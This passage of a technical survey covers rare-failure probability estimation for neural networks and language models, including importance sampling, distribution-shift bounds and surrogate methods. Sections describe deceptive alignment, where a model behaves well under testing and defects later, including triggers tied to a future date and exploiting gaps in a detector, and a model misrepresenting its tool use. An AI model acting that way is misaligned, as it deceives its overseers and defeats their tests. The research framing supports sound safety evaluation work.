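The score S rises as the event becomes more likely. For the event "this token appears somewhere in the text", S is the copy's average log-probability for the token across positions in the text. R penalizes moving away from the original model. It compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, so it provides information even when the event never occurs in the batch.

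The method sets λ from the effective sample size, and raises λ when the texts' weights become too uneven. While the event is rare in the batches, the method uses the weights of all texts. Once a tenth of the texts contain the event, it uses only the weights of those texts. After 300 batches of 128 texts, it stops training the copy and draws new texts for the final estimate.

The score S doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, S could reward any attempt to delete data. Texts in which the agent lacks the extra permissions waste some samples but do no other harm. It is worse if S leaves out one way the event can happen, because the proposal may then rarely produce texts of that kind, and the effective sample size won't show that they are missing.

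### Why only simple events have reliable references

To check an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by plain sampling, a tester would need about 10¹¹ texts. For the appearance of a single token t, there is a shortcut:

$$P = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[t \notin y_{<\ell}]\; p(t \mid x,\, y_{<\ell})\right]$$

Each term is the chance that t first appears at position ℓ. Because t can first appear at only one position, the terms add up to P. An ordinary text contributes a small positive number even if t never appears in it. The same text can be used for every other token in the vocabulary, because the model computes all their probabilities anyway. For the rarest events in two of their settings, Yang and colleagues estimate the error of these references at 0.74% and 1.32%.

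No such formula exists for a harmful answer. A judge has to read the finished text, so each sample yields only a 0 or a 1, and almost all of them are 0. Even an event that requires three particular words is harder to check, because only texts that already contain the first two contribute to the reference. The best-tested events therefore don't need importance sampling, since the formula takes less compute and is more accurate. These tests show whether the method can build a good proposal, but they don't establish how accurate it is on harmful text.

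### Results on 319 events

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion, using texts 10 to 50 tokens long. They required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability P, a much looser standard than a 10% error. By the rule of three, plain sampling meets the factor-of-ten requirement with about 3/P texts.

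To estimate the probabilities of single tokens in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, where those probabilities were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 texts on average, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Training the proposal takes most of the computation. With training included, the saving was about 950-fold for 50-token texts and 1,750-fold for 10-token texts. The saving stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level plotted, the strictest of which required estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about three. Over all 80 single-token tests with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median saving was 5,670-fold for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

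The saving was much smaller for events with several words. The next table shows four such events, all in 10-token texts from GPT-2 Small. A saving below 1 means the method used more computation than plain sampling.

| Required words | Probability | Saving in texts | Saving with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, people (in order) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.42 |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
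| the, was, people (any order) | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.09 |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

For words in a fixed order, the method becomes worthwhile when the probability drops below about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Words in any order are harder, and the savings are smaller, because the proposal has to cover all six orders. A harmful answer can take far more than six forms, so these smaller savings are probably a better guide to the method's performance on real failures. Savings were also generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small.

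Other ways of searching through texts did worse on these events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk that repeatedly rewrites parts of a text. Yang and colleagues gave this walk 1.38 times the computation that their own method needs, including training, for a 128-text estimate. The walk accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but never found an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

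### From tested prompts to unseen ones

A good estimate of Q for one prompt is a poor guide to Q for similar prompts. The New York and Columbia team had a language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated harm rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, although nobody can check the lower figure.

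A developer therefore needs the distribution of Q over prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts for which Q is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is then

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one prompt does so is 9.5% for 1,000 prompts and over 99.99% for 100,000. But a tester who has measured only 1,000 prompts will probably not have seen such a prompt, so they cannot determine F(τ) from the data alone.

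Jones and colleagues fill this gap with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns. The tester measures Q for a small set of prompts, fits one of these patterns to the highest values, and uses it to extrapolate to the number of prompts expected after release. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested.

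Forecasts this far beyond the tested sample are sensitive to the fitted pattern. Suppose the highest Q among 1,000 tested prompts is 10⁻⁶, and the fitted pattern is that the maximum triples each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast for a million prompts is then 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the maximum actually grows fivefold each time, it will be 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, nearly five times the forecast.

The forecasts also depend on how the tester measures Q. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling took too much computation, so they instead used the probability of one fixed, hand-written answer. That probability leaves out every other harmful answer, so it understates Q by an amount that varies between prompts. Importance sampling can estimate Q more accurately.

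The New York and Columbia team tried this on their 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the worst harm rates among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the rewordings at random, so the first group contained another version of nearly every request in the second. Real users will also ask about things none of the tested prompts cover.

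## When deployment inputs differ from the tested distribution

A network's failure probability depends on its input distribution, so it can change after release even if the network does not. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts deployment failures by multiplying the tested failure rate by the expected number of queries. This works only if users' prompts cause failures about as often as the test prompts did. In the running example, where x is standard normal and the system fails when x > 4, the forecast for a million uses is about 32 failures. If the mean of x shifts to 1 in deployment, the system will fail about 1,350 times.

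### The mean density ratio

Let p′ be the input distribution in deployment and P′ the failure probability under it. If every failing input that can occur under p′ could also occur under p, then

$$P' = \int \mathbf{1}[g(x)\le 0]\;\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\;p(x)\,dx = P\cdot \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\;\Big|\; g(x)\le 0\right]$$

The new failure probability is therefore the old one multiplied by the mean density ratio p′/p over the failure set. The ratio on safe inputs does not affect this probability.

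When the mean moves from 0 to 1, the ratio is e^{x−1/2}. It ranges only from 0.22 to 1.65 between x = −1 and x = 1, where most inputs lie, but it is 33 at x = 4 and 90 at x = 5. Its mean over the failure set is about 43, which raises the failure probability from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.35 × 10⁻³. The increase is larger for rarer failures. If the system failed only above 6, with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ before the shift, the same shift would make failures 290 times as common.

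### How far the failure probability can rise

A tester rarely knows p′ exactly but may be able to bound how far it differs from p. If the density ratio p′/p is at most M on the failure set, then P′ ≤ MP. Suppose a developer tests a model on all its traffic and then releases it only to a group that sent 1% of that traffic. If the distribution of the group's inputs stays the same, the ratio is 100 for those inputs and zero for all others, so the failure probability can rise at most 100-fold. The shifted normal distribution has no such bound, because its density ratio, e^{x−1/2}, grows without limit as x increases.

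The second moment of the ratio gives a bound in that case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$P' \le \sqrt{P\;\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

For a shift of one standard deviation, the second moment is e, or about 2.72, and the bound is 9.3 × 10⁻³. This is seven times the actual value. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give the exact worst case for rare failures:

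$$P'_{\max} = P + \sqrt{\chi^2\,P(1-P)}$$

Here χ² is the second moment minus 1, and the result is 7.4 × 10⁻³. The worst distribution multiplies the density of every failing input by one factor and the density of every safe input by another. Any other distribution with the same P′ has a χ² at least as large, so the worst case depends only on P and χ², not on where the failures lie.

A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p′/p) over draws from p′, is much weaker. The divergence is 0.5 for the shifted normal distribution. The largest failure probability at a divergence D solves

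$$P'\log\frac{P'}{P} + (1-P')\log\frac{1-P'}{1-P} = D$$

For D = 0.5, this gives P′ of about 7.4%, roughly 2,300 times the original value. The increase can be this large because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of 2,300 is only 7.8, and it applies to 7.4% of the inputs. The second moment averages the squared ratio and would be about 170 for this distribution.

Making failures rarer does little to lower this worst case. If a repair reduced the original failure probability P from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, the worst case at a divergence of 0.5 would only fall from 7.4% to 3.1%. Under a limit on χ², the repair lowers the worst case more, but P′ still falls only with the square root of P. Covering shifted distributions also requires many more tests without a failure. If the distribution does not change, 3,000 such tests are enough for 95% confidence that the failure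 probability will stay below 10⁻³. To cover every distribution with the same χ² as the shifted normal, P must be below 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about five million tests.

Dangerous shifts can also be hard to notice. Suppose 99.9% of deployment inputs follow p and the remaining 0.1% are failing inputs. The failure probability then rises more than 30-fold, but the divergence can be as low as 0.0026. A sample of 1,000 deployment inputs would contain one of the added inputs on average, and general statistics such as the mean would barely change.

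### Reweighting stored tests

If the tester knows p′, the tests already run may be enough to estimate the new failure probability. For inputs drawn from a proposal distribution q, the estimate is

$$\hat P' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\le 0]\;\frac{p'(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Reweighting the tests for a new input distribution needs no new runs of the network, because the test results stay the same. In the one-sided example, the 450 draws from N(4,1) gave the original failure probability to within 10%. With weights of e^{7.5−3x}, the same draws give the failure probability for an input mean of 1 to within about 9%.

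Reweighting fails if the stored tests poorly cover the failures that are most likely under p′. Suppose the system also fails below −4 and the mean moves to −1. The true failure probability is then 1.35 × 10⁻³, almost all of it from inputs below −4. The draws from N(4,1) contain no such inputs, so they give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 11%. This estimate is 4,700 times too low, whereas missing the same region only halved the estimate under the original distribution.

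*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a general limit on the number of samples. The critical sample size is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampling distribution to the distribution of interest, restricted to the failure set. The second moment of the weights can be misleading here, because a few very large weights can make it infinite while D remains finite. For plain sampling from an unchanged distribution, e^D is exactly 1/P, where P is the failure probability.

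In high dimensions, even a slight change in the input distribution can greatly increase the number of samples needed to reweight old results. Suppose a tester has stored results for 784-pixel images with standard normal noise, and a new camera makes every pixel brighter by 0.3 standard deviations. Each pixel adds 0.045 to the divergence, for a total of 35. Reweighting the old results would take on the order of 10¹⁵ samples, so running new tests would be far quicker.

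For photographs and real prompts, nobody has a formula for either density. A tester can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish tested inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a probability c(x) that x came from deployment, c(x)/(1 − c(x)) estimates the ratio of the deployment density to the tested density at x. But failing inputs are too rare for the classifier to learn the ratio for them. In the running example, 10,000 inputs of each kind would include about 14 failures from deployment and probably none from testing.

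No reweighting can account for inputs that were impossible under p. The full formula for the new failure probability has an extra term:

$$P' = P\cdot \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\;\Big|\; g(x)\le 0\right] + \Pr_{p'}\big[g(x)\le 0,\; p(x)=0\big]$$

If 1% of deployment inputs involve a new tool that no test included, and the model fails on a tenth of them, these inputs alone contribute 10⁻³ to the failure probability. The bounds based on χ² and the Kullback–Leibler divergence exclude such inputs by assumption. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues note, an event with zero probability under the tested distribution p also has zero probability under every distribution that these bounds cover.

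### Uncertain parameters and intervals of distributions

Structural engineers often know the general form of an input distribution but have few measurements from which to estimate its parameters. They can then treat the failure probability as a function of those parameters, θ:

$$P(\theta) = \int \mathbf{1}[g(x)\le 0]\;p(x\mid\theta)\,dx$$

In the running example, the failure probability is Φ(−(4 − μ)/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input. Suppose an engineer estimates μ = 0 and σ = 1 from 50 measurements, with standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.1. Moving both estimates two standard errors in the unfavourable direction gives μ = 0.28, σ = 1.2 and a failure probability of 9.7 × 10⁻⁴. Moving them two standard errors in the favourable direction gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is smaller by a factor of 22,000. Running more tests of the system would not narrow this range,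 so the engineer needs more measurements of the inputs.

In *Rare failure event analysis of structures under mixed uncertainties*, Wei, Bi and colleagues (2019) combine subset simulation with active learning to estimate the failure probability P(θ) when failures are rarer than one in a million. They report that the method needs few training samples, and illustrate it with one numerical example. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) also extends subset simulation to distributions inferred from small data sets.

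If even the form of the distribution is uncertain, the engineer can set lower and upper limits on the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that a value is at most x. The region between the limits is called a *probability box*, or p-box. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) uses surrogates for two kinds of p-box. A parametric p-box allows only one family of distributions, such as normals with a mean between −1 and 1. A free p-box allows any distribution between the limits.

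To find the range of failure probabilities for a free p-box, the engineer draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each input. The two limits turn u into an interval of possible input values, I(u), and the engineer looks for the lowest and highest values of g in that interval:

$$P_{\min} = \Pr\Big[\max_{x\in I(u)} g(x)\le 0\Big], \qquad P_{\max} = \Pr\Big[\min_{x\in I(u)} g(x)\le 0\Big]$$

For the box just described and a system that fails above 4, both kinds of p-box give failure probabilities between 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.35 × 10⁻³. If the system fails only between 4 and 4.1, the worst normal distribution gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, but a free p-box allows 1.35 × 10⁻³ because its distributions can concentrate probability in that narrow range. Each draw now requires a search over an interval, which explains the use of surrogates.

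### Changing one input's distribution

Engineers may also want to know which part of the input distribution they most need to get right. To find out, they change the density of one input x_i from p_i to a perturbed version p_{iδ}, leave the other inputs alone and recompute the failure probability. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) applies this approach to carbon dioxide storage. If the inputs are independent and the stored tests came from p, the new probability is approximately

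$$\hat P_{i\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g(x_j)\le 0]\;\frac{p_{i\delta}(x_{j,i})}{p_i(x_{j,i})}$$

where x_{j,i} is the value of input i in test j. A large change in the failure probability means that the input is influential. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to define the perturbations, and calculates its sensitivity index from the simulations already run to estimate P. Monteiro and colleagues also reuse stored failures to rank inputs, but they keep the input distribution fixed.

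Changing one input at a time can make a network with many inputs look more robust than it is. Suppose the inputs are 784 pixels with standard normal noise, the failure boundary is flat and 4 units from the average input, and every pixel has the same effect on the distance to the boundary, with higher values closer to failure. Raising the mean of one pixel by 0.1 multiplies the failure probability by only 1.015. Raising the means of all the pixels by 0.1 moves the average input 2.8 units closer to the boundary, and the failure probability rises from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.115. A change in lighting would affect many pixels at once, so the tester should also perturb groups of inputs that tend to change together.

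### The worst case within a given distance

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) calculates the highest failure probability among all distributions within a given *Wasserstein distance* of p. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that inputs drawn from p would have to move to follow the other distribution. Unlike the divergence bounds, a bound on this distance allows distributions that include inputs that were impossible under p.

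To raise the failure probability most within a distance limit δ, one moves the safe inputs closest to the failure set F to its edge until the limit is reached. If d(x, F) is the distance from x to the failure set, the worst-case probability is

$$P^* = \Pr_p\big[d(x,F)\le u^*\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_p\big[d(x,F)^2\,;\; d(x,F)\le u^*\big] = \delta^2$$

The second equation sets the radius u*. Inputs beyond that radius contribute zero to the average. P* is then the ordinary probability that an input falls in an enlarged failure set. In the running example with δ = 1, the worst distribution moves every input between about 1 and 4 up to 4, and the system fails 15.8% of the time.

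The next table shows how much the worst case depends on the chosen measure. The normal distribution with mean 1 just meets each of the last three limits.

| Assumption about deployment inputs | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Same as tested | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Normal with mean 1 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
| Second moment of the density ratio at most e | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence at most 0.5 | 7.4% |
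| Wasserstein distance at most 1 | 15.8% |

Ahn and colleagues estimate both u* and P* from a single importance sample. In one test, the failure set was a narrow wedge in two dimensions with its tip 5 units from the origin, and δ was 0.001. The ordinary failure probability was about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the worst-case probability was 3.08 × 10⁻⁶, about 360 times as high. With ten million samples, their method had a margin of error of 0.04%, compared with 20% for plain sampling. After allowing for its longer running time, it was about 25,000 times as efficient.

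They also prove that the worst-case probability falls much more slowly than the ordinary one as the failure set moves away from the origin. In the wedge example, moving the tip from 4 to 5 makes the ordinary failure probability about 130 times smaller, but the worst-case probability only 7.5 times smaller. For very rare failures, the choice of δ can therefore matter more than the estimate of P.

The method assumes normally distributed inputs and a convex failure set, so it does not cover even the two-sided example. Applying it to a neural network would also require the distance from each sampled input to the nearest failure. Adversarial attacks can overestimate this distance, which would make the worst case look better than it is.

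### A forecast checked after release

These worst cases assume that the inputs change in the most harmful way possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of a new model's behaviour under real changes in inputs. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the results with their forecasts.

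Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but after the model was released and the method was improved. These predictions did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer than that assumption in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

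The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in conversations had a modest effect.

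Forecasts based on older conversations were less accurate but still useful. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

These results are a useful corrective to the worst-case bounds, but they apply to successive models in the same chat product and to fairly common failures. Disallowed content occurred in roughly 1 to 110 of every 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues point out that simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million, and they suggest importance sampling as a possible remedy. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that arise only when a model has new capabilities or tools. No published study appears to have compared an estimate from importance sampling, splitting or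 a surrogate with the failure rate observed after release.

### A distribution wide enough to include everything

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes testing on a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input that could occur in deployment. The Center is a research organisation that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human interests. If its wide distribution D gives every input at least 1/M of its probability in deployment, the bound on the density ratio gives

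$$P' \le M\,P_D$$

where P_D is the failure probability under D. A sufficiently small P_D would then guarantee a low failure rate without anyone having to know the deployment distribution.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Mark Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2024) suggests two ways to construct D. The tester can add noise to the training inputs, which in the limit makes all inputs equally likely. Alternatively, D can be the procedure a red team uses to produce inputs meant to provoke failures. P_D is then the chance that one red-team attempt succeeds, which may be above zero even if no attempt has succeeded so far.

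With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives each 100-token prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. If a single prompt is catastrophic and users send it often, P_D would have to be accurate at that scale to reveal the danger. Nearly all the other prompts would be gibberish, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution may be highly unrealistic.

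Since nobody could find failures this rare by sampling, the Center hopes to estimate their probability from the network's internal structure. In its example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. As with activation extrapolation, the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the assumption of independence holds.

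The Center argues that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because it mainly wants to detect *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well during testing so that it can cause harm later. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model might occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. An estimator would then only need to distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones.

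This requires a strict definition of catastrophe and a reliable way to detect one. The Center counts only events that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life on Earth, and excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. It suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, with extra time to examine each action and question the stronger model. But a wide distribution will also contain inputs on which the detector wrongly flags a harmless model's actions. If that happens on one in 10¹² inputs and a deceptive model reveals its deception on one in 10¹⁵, the estimates for the two models will hardly differ. The detector might also be unable to recognise some catastrophic actions, and a deceptive model with information about this gap could take one of them.

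People may also choose inputs on purpose to cause failures. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 10⁻⁹, an attacker who makes a billion independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts will usually need far fewer. The Center notes that users may put more effort into such a search than the red team did.

A deceptive model could also misbehave only under certain conditions. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could catch this model by varying the date in their prompts. But a model might instead misbehave only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve in the future. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't write that input, and a wide distribution would give it a negligible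 probability. The Center concedes that its proposal would miss some deceptive models for this reason. It hopes that future estimators can use any information the model has about the inputs it will receive.

Wu and Hilton cite distribution shift as a reason to estimate the probability of rare outputs, but their experiments did not test the wide-distribution proposal because they used narrow distributions of short token strings. Eric (2025) reports in *ARC progress update* that the Center has since focused on the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs.

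## When the surrogate is wrong

An estimate of the failure probability from a surrogate alone can be badly wrong even if the surrogate predicts the network accurately on almost every input. The estimate depends only on whether each prediction is above or below zero, and when failures are rare, a few predictions with the wrong sign can outweigh all the true failures.

### The disagreement bound

Let ĝ be the surrogate's prediction of the performance function g, and let P̂ be the probability that ĝ is zero or below. A *false alarm* is an input that passes although the surrogate predicts a failure. A *missed failure* is an input that fails although the surrogate predicts a pass. If their probabilities under the input distribution p are A and M, then

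$$\hat P - P = A - M, \qquad |\hat P - P| \le A + M$$

Inputs on which the surrogate and the network agree add the same amount to P̂ and P, so they don't affect the error. The error is at most A + M, the probability that the surrogate and the network disagree about failure.

This bound is useful only if disagreement is much rarer than failure. In the running example, where the system fails when x > 4, a surrogate that gives the right sign on 99.99% of inputs can disagree with the system with probability 10⁻⁴, about three times P. Small errors in the boundary also matter, since placing it at 3.9 raises the estimate by 52% and placing it at 4.1 lowers it by 35%.

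Li and Xiu (2010) show in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* that a surrogate can be arbitrarily close to g and still give the wrong failure probability. In their examples, an input fails only if g is below zero. If g is zero everywhere, nothing fails, but a surrogate that predicts −0.000001 everywhere gives a failure probability of 1. In another example, g is −1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, so the true failure probability is 1/2. Polynomials fitted to this function oscillate around zero on the safe half, which keeps the estimate near 3/4 no matter how many terms the polynomials have.

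Both examples are unusual because a large share of the inputs lies exactly on the boundary. If the surrogate's error is below ε everywhere, its sign can be wrong only where g is within ε of zero, so few inputs are affected if few lie near the boundary. But testers usually know at most the average error, which can be tiny even when the error in a rare region is large.

### False alarms and missed regions

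Testing usually exposes false alarms, because active learning and importance sampling both run the network on inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail. Each false alarm wastes one test, and the next fit corrects the prediction. A missed failure region is more dangerous because the surrogate predicts that every input in it is safe, so the search is unlikely to test there.

Suppose the surrogate misses a failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁷, and the tester draws a pool of a million candidates from p. The chance that the pool contains no input from that region is

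$$(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

AK-MCS stops once the sign of every candidate in its pool is predicted with enough confidence. It can therefore stop when the pool contains no inputs from the region. The pool would need about 30 million candidates for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the pool contains such an input, AK-MCS may not test it, because a predicted value of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 already passes the stopping rule.

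### Running the true system near the boundary

Li and Xiu's *hybrid method* uses the surrogate only where its prediction is far from zero:

1. Fit a surrogate and choose a threshold γ.
2. Draw a large sample from p and compute ĝ for every input.
3. Count an input as a failure if ĝ < −γ and as safe if ĝ > γ.
4. Run the true system on the remaining inputs and use the actual results.
5. Report the share of failures in the whole sample.

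After step 4, a wrong sign can remain only where the surrogate is off by more than γ. If e is the surrogate's root-mean-square error under p, this gives

$$|P - P_{\text{hybrid}}| \;\le\; \Pr\big[\,|g-\hat g| > \gamma\,\big] \;\le\; \frac{e^2}{\gamma^2}$$

The surrogate doesn't have to converge to g, but a poor one requires a larger γ and therefore more runs of the true system. The number of runs can grow very quickly. To guarantee an error below 10% of P in the running example, γ must be about 560 times e. With g = 4 − x and e = 0.001, the tester would run the true system on about 900 of 3.2 million draws. With e = 0.01, the tester would run it on 95% of them.

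The tester also has to know e, and random tests are a poor way to measure it. If the surrogate is off by 3 in a region with a probability of 10⁻⁷, that region alone contributes 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the mean squared error, almost all of the 10⁻⁶ that e = 0.001 allows. Ten thousand random tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing the region.

Li and Xiu therefore also propose a version that needs no γ. It sorts the sample by |ĝ|, runs the true system on the 100 inputs closest to zero, then on the next 100, and stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. They tried it on a quantity that decays at a random rate, with a failure probability of about 0.0036. With a 15th-order polynomial as the surrogate, 200 runs gave the same answer as a million plain samples. With a 5th-order polynomial, the method stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the true value. A cruder 3rd-order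 polynomial had a smaller error, 0.0007, because the method went on for 28,700 runs. A batch that leaves the estimate unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the remaining predictions are right, and if the surrogate misses a failure region where ĝ is large, those inputs are far down the sorted list.

*A Hierarchical Neural Hybrid Method for Failure Probability Estimation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) uses neural networks of 6, 15 and 30 layers as surrogates. The smallest network classifies every input, the larger ones recheck inputs nearer the failure boundary, and the method runs the true system on the nearest inputs. On a problem with 50 variables, the method estimated a failure probability of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ from 2,000 true runs, half of them for training. Five million plain samples gave 2.22 × 10⁻⁴. The boundary in this problem is flat, so the first-order method gives the exact answer,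 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. On a diffusion problem with 48 variables, the estimate from 2,000 runs was within about 4% of the reference value.

The error guarantee from Li, Tang and colleagues assumes that missed failures become rarer along a fixed curve with distance from the surrogate's boundary. They justify this assumption by its fit to their numerical results. A separate failure region that the surrogate confidently classifies as safe would violate it.

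### A correction factor from true tests

In Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, the surrogate only decides where to sample. Let π(x) be the chance of failure that a Gaussian process predicts at x. The proposal distribution is

$$q(x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,p(x)}{P_\varepsilon}, \qquad P_\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_p[\pi(x)]$$

The importance weight p/q is then P_ε/π(x). Since P_ε is a constant, the failure probability splits into two factors:

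$$P = P_\varepsilon \cdot \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[g(x)\le 0]}{\pi(x)}\right]$$

P_ε is the surrogate's own estimate, and α corrects it. The method has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the current q with a Markov chain, group them into clusters, run the true system on the cluster centres and refit. Repeat until the surrogate predicts each test well from the others.
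2. Average π over many draws from p to estimate P_ε. This requires no true runs.
3. Draw new inputs from q, run the true system on them and average the results to estimate α.
4. Multiply the two estimates.

On a problem with 100 variables, the surrogate alone gave a failure probability of 1.83 × 10⁻³. Multiplying by the correction factor of 0.93 brought the estimate to 1.70 × 10⁻³, close to the plain-sampling value of 1.73 × 10⁻³. This took 2,700 true runs, compared with 1.45 million for plain sampling. The reduction was much smaller for the buckling of a thin shell roof. Dubourg and colleagues used about 560 runs to fit the surrogate and another 9,464 to estimate the probability, compared with 20,000 for subset simulation at similar accuracy. When the surrogate is less accurate, most of the true runs go toward the correction.

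The correction is unbiased if q is positive on every failing input. A Gaussian process formally meets this condition, because π is never exactly zero at an untested input, but π can be so small that the tester never samples there. Suppose the system also fails when x < −4, and the surrogate is correct above 4 but gives π = 10⁻⁶ below −4. The true correction factor is 2. There is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,000 draws from q falls below −4. In that case the measured factor is exactly 1, with no scatter, as it would be with a perfect surrogate.

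### Erring on the safe side

An engineer who has to certify a system may prefer to overestimate P. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) defines a conservative estimate as an upper bound on P, ideally within a factor of ten of it. Most surrogate methods guarantee only that the estimate converges to P as the number of tests grows. Bousquet considers this too weak for certification authorities, because nobody can tell when an expensive study has run enough tests for the estimate to be close to P.

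One simple approach is to count an input as failing unless its predicted value is several standard deviations above zero. Whether this gives a true upper bound on the failure probability depends on the standard deviations. In the earlier AK-MCS example, the surrogate had three passing tests, at x = −3, 0 and 3. A margin of two standard deviations gives an estimate of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true failure probability. A margin of three gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about five times the true value. The tester cannot tell from those three tests that two standard deviations are too few.

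Firmer bounds require an assumption about the shape of the failure set. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) assumes that the set is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if an input fails, so does any input that is at least as large in every coordinate. For example, if a car crashes on a slippery road when the car ahead brakes, it also crashes when the road is more slippery and the car ahead brakes harder. If an input passes, then every input that is smaller in all coordinates must pass too.

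Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to recognise failures, then lowers the threshold for predicting failure until the predicted failure region includes every input that passing tests have not ruled out as a failure. Under the assumption, this region contains the whole failure set. The method then finds the region's dominating points, builds a proposal distribution from them and estimates the region's probability, which is an upper bound on P. If the surrogate is poor, the bound is loose but still valid.

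The assumption is plausible for some driving problems but hard to defend for images. Brightening a pixel can make a wrong label more or less likely, depending on the other pixels.

### A closer estimate without the bound

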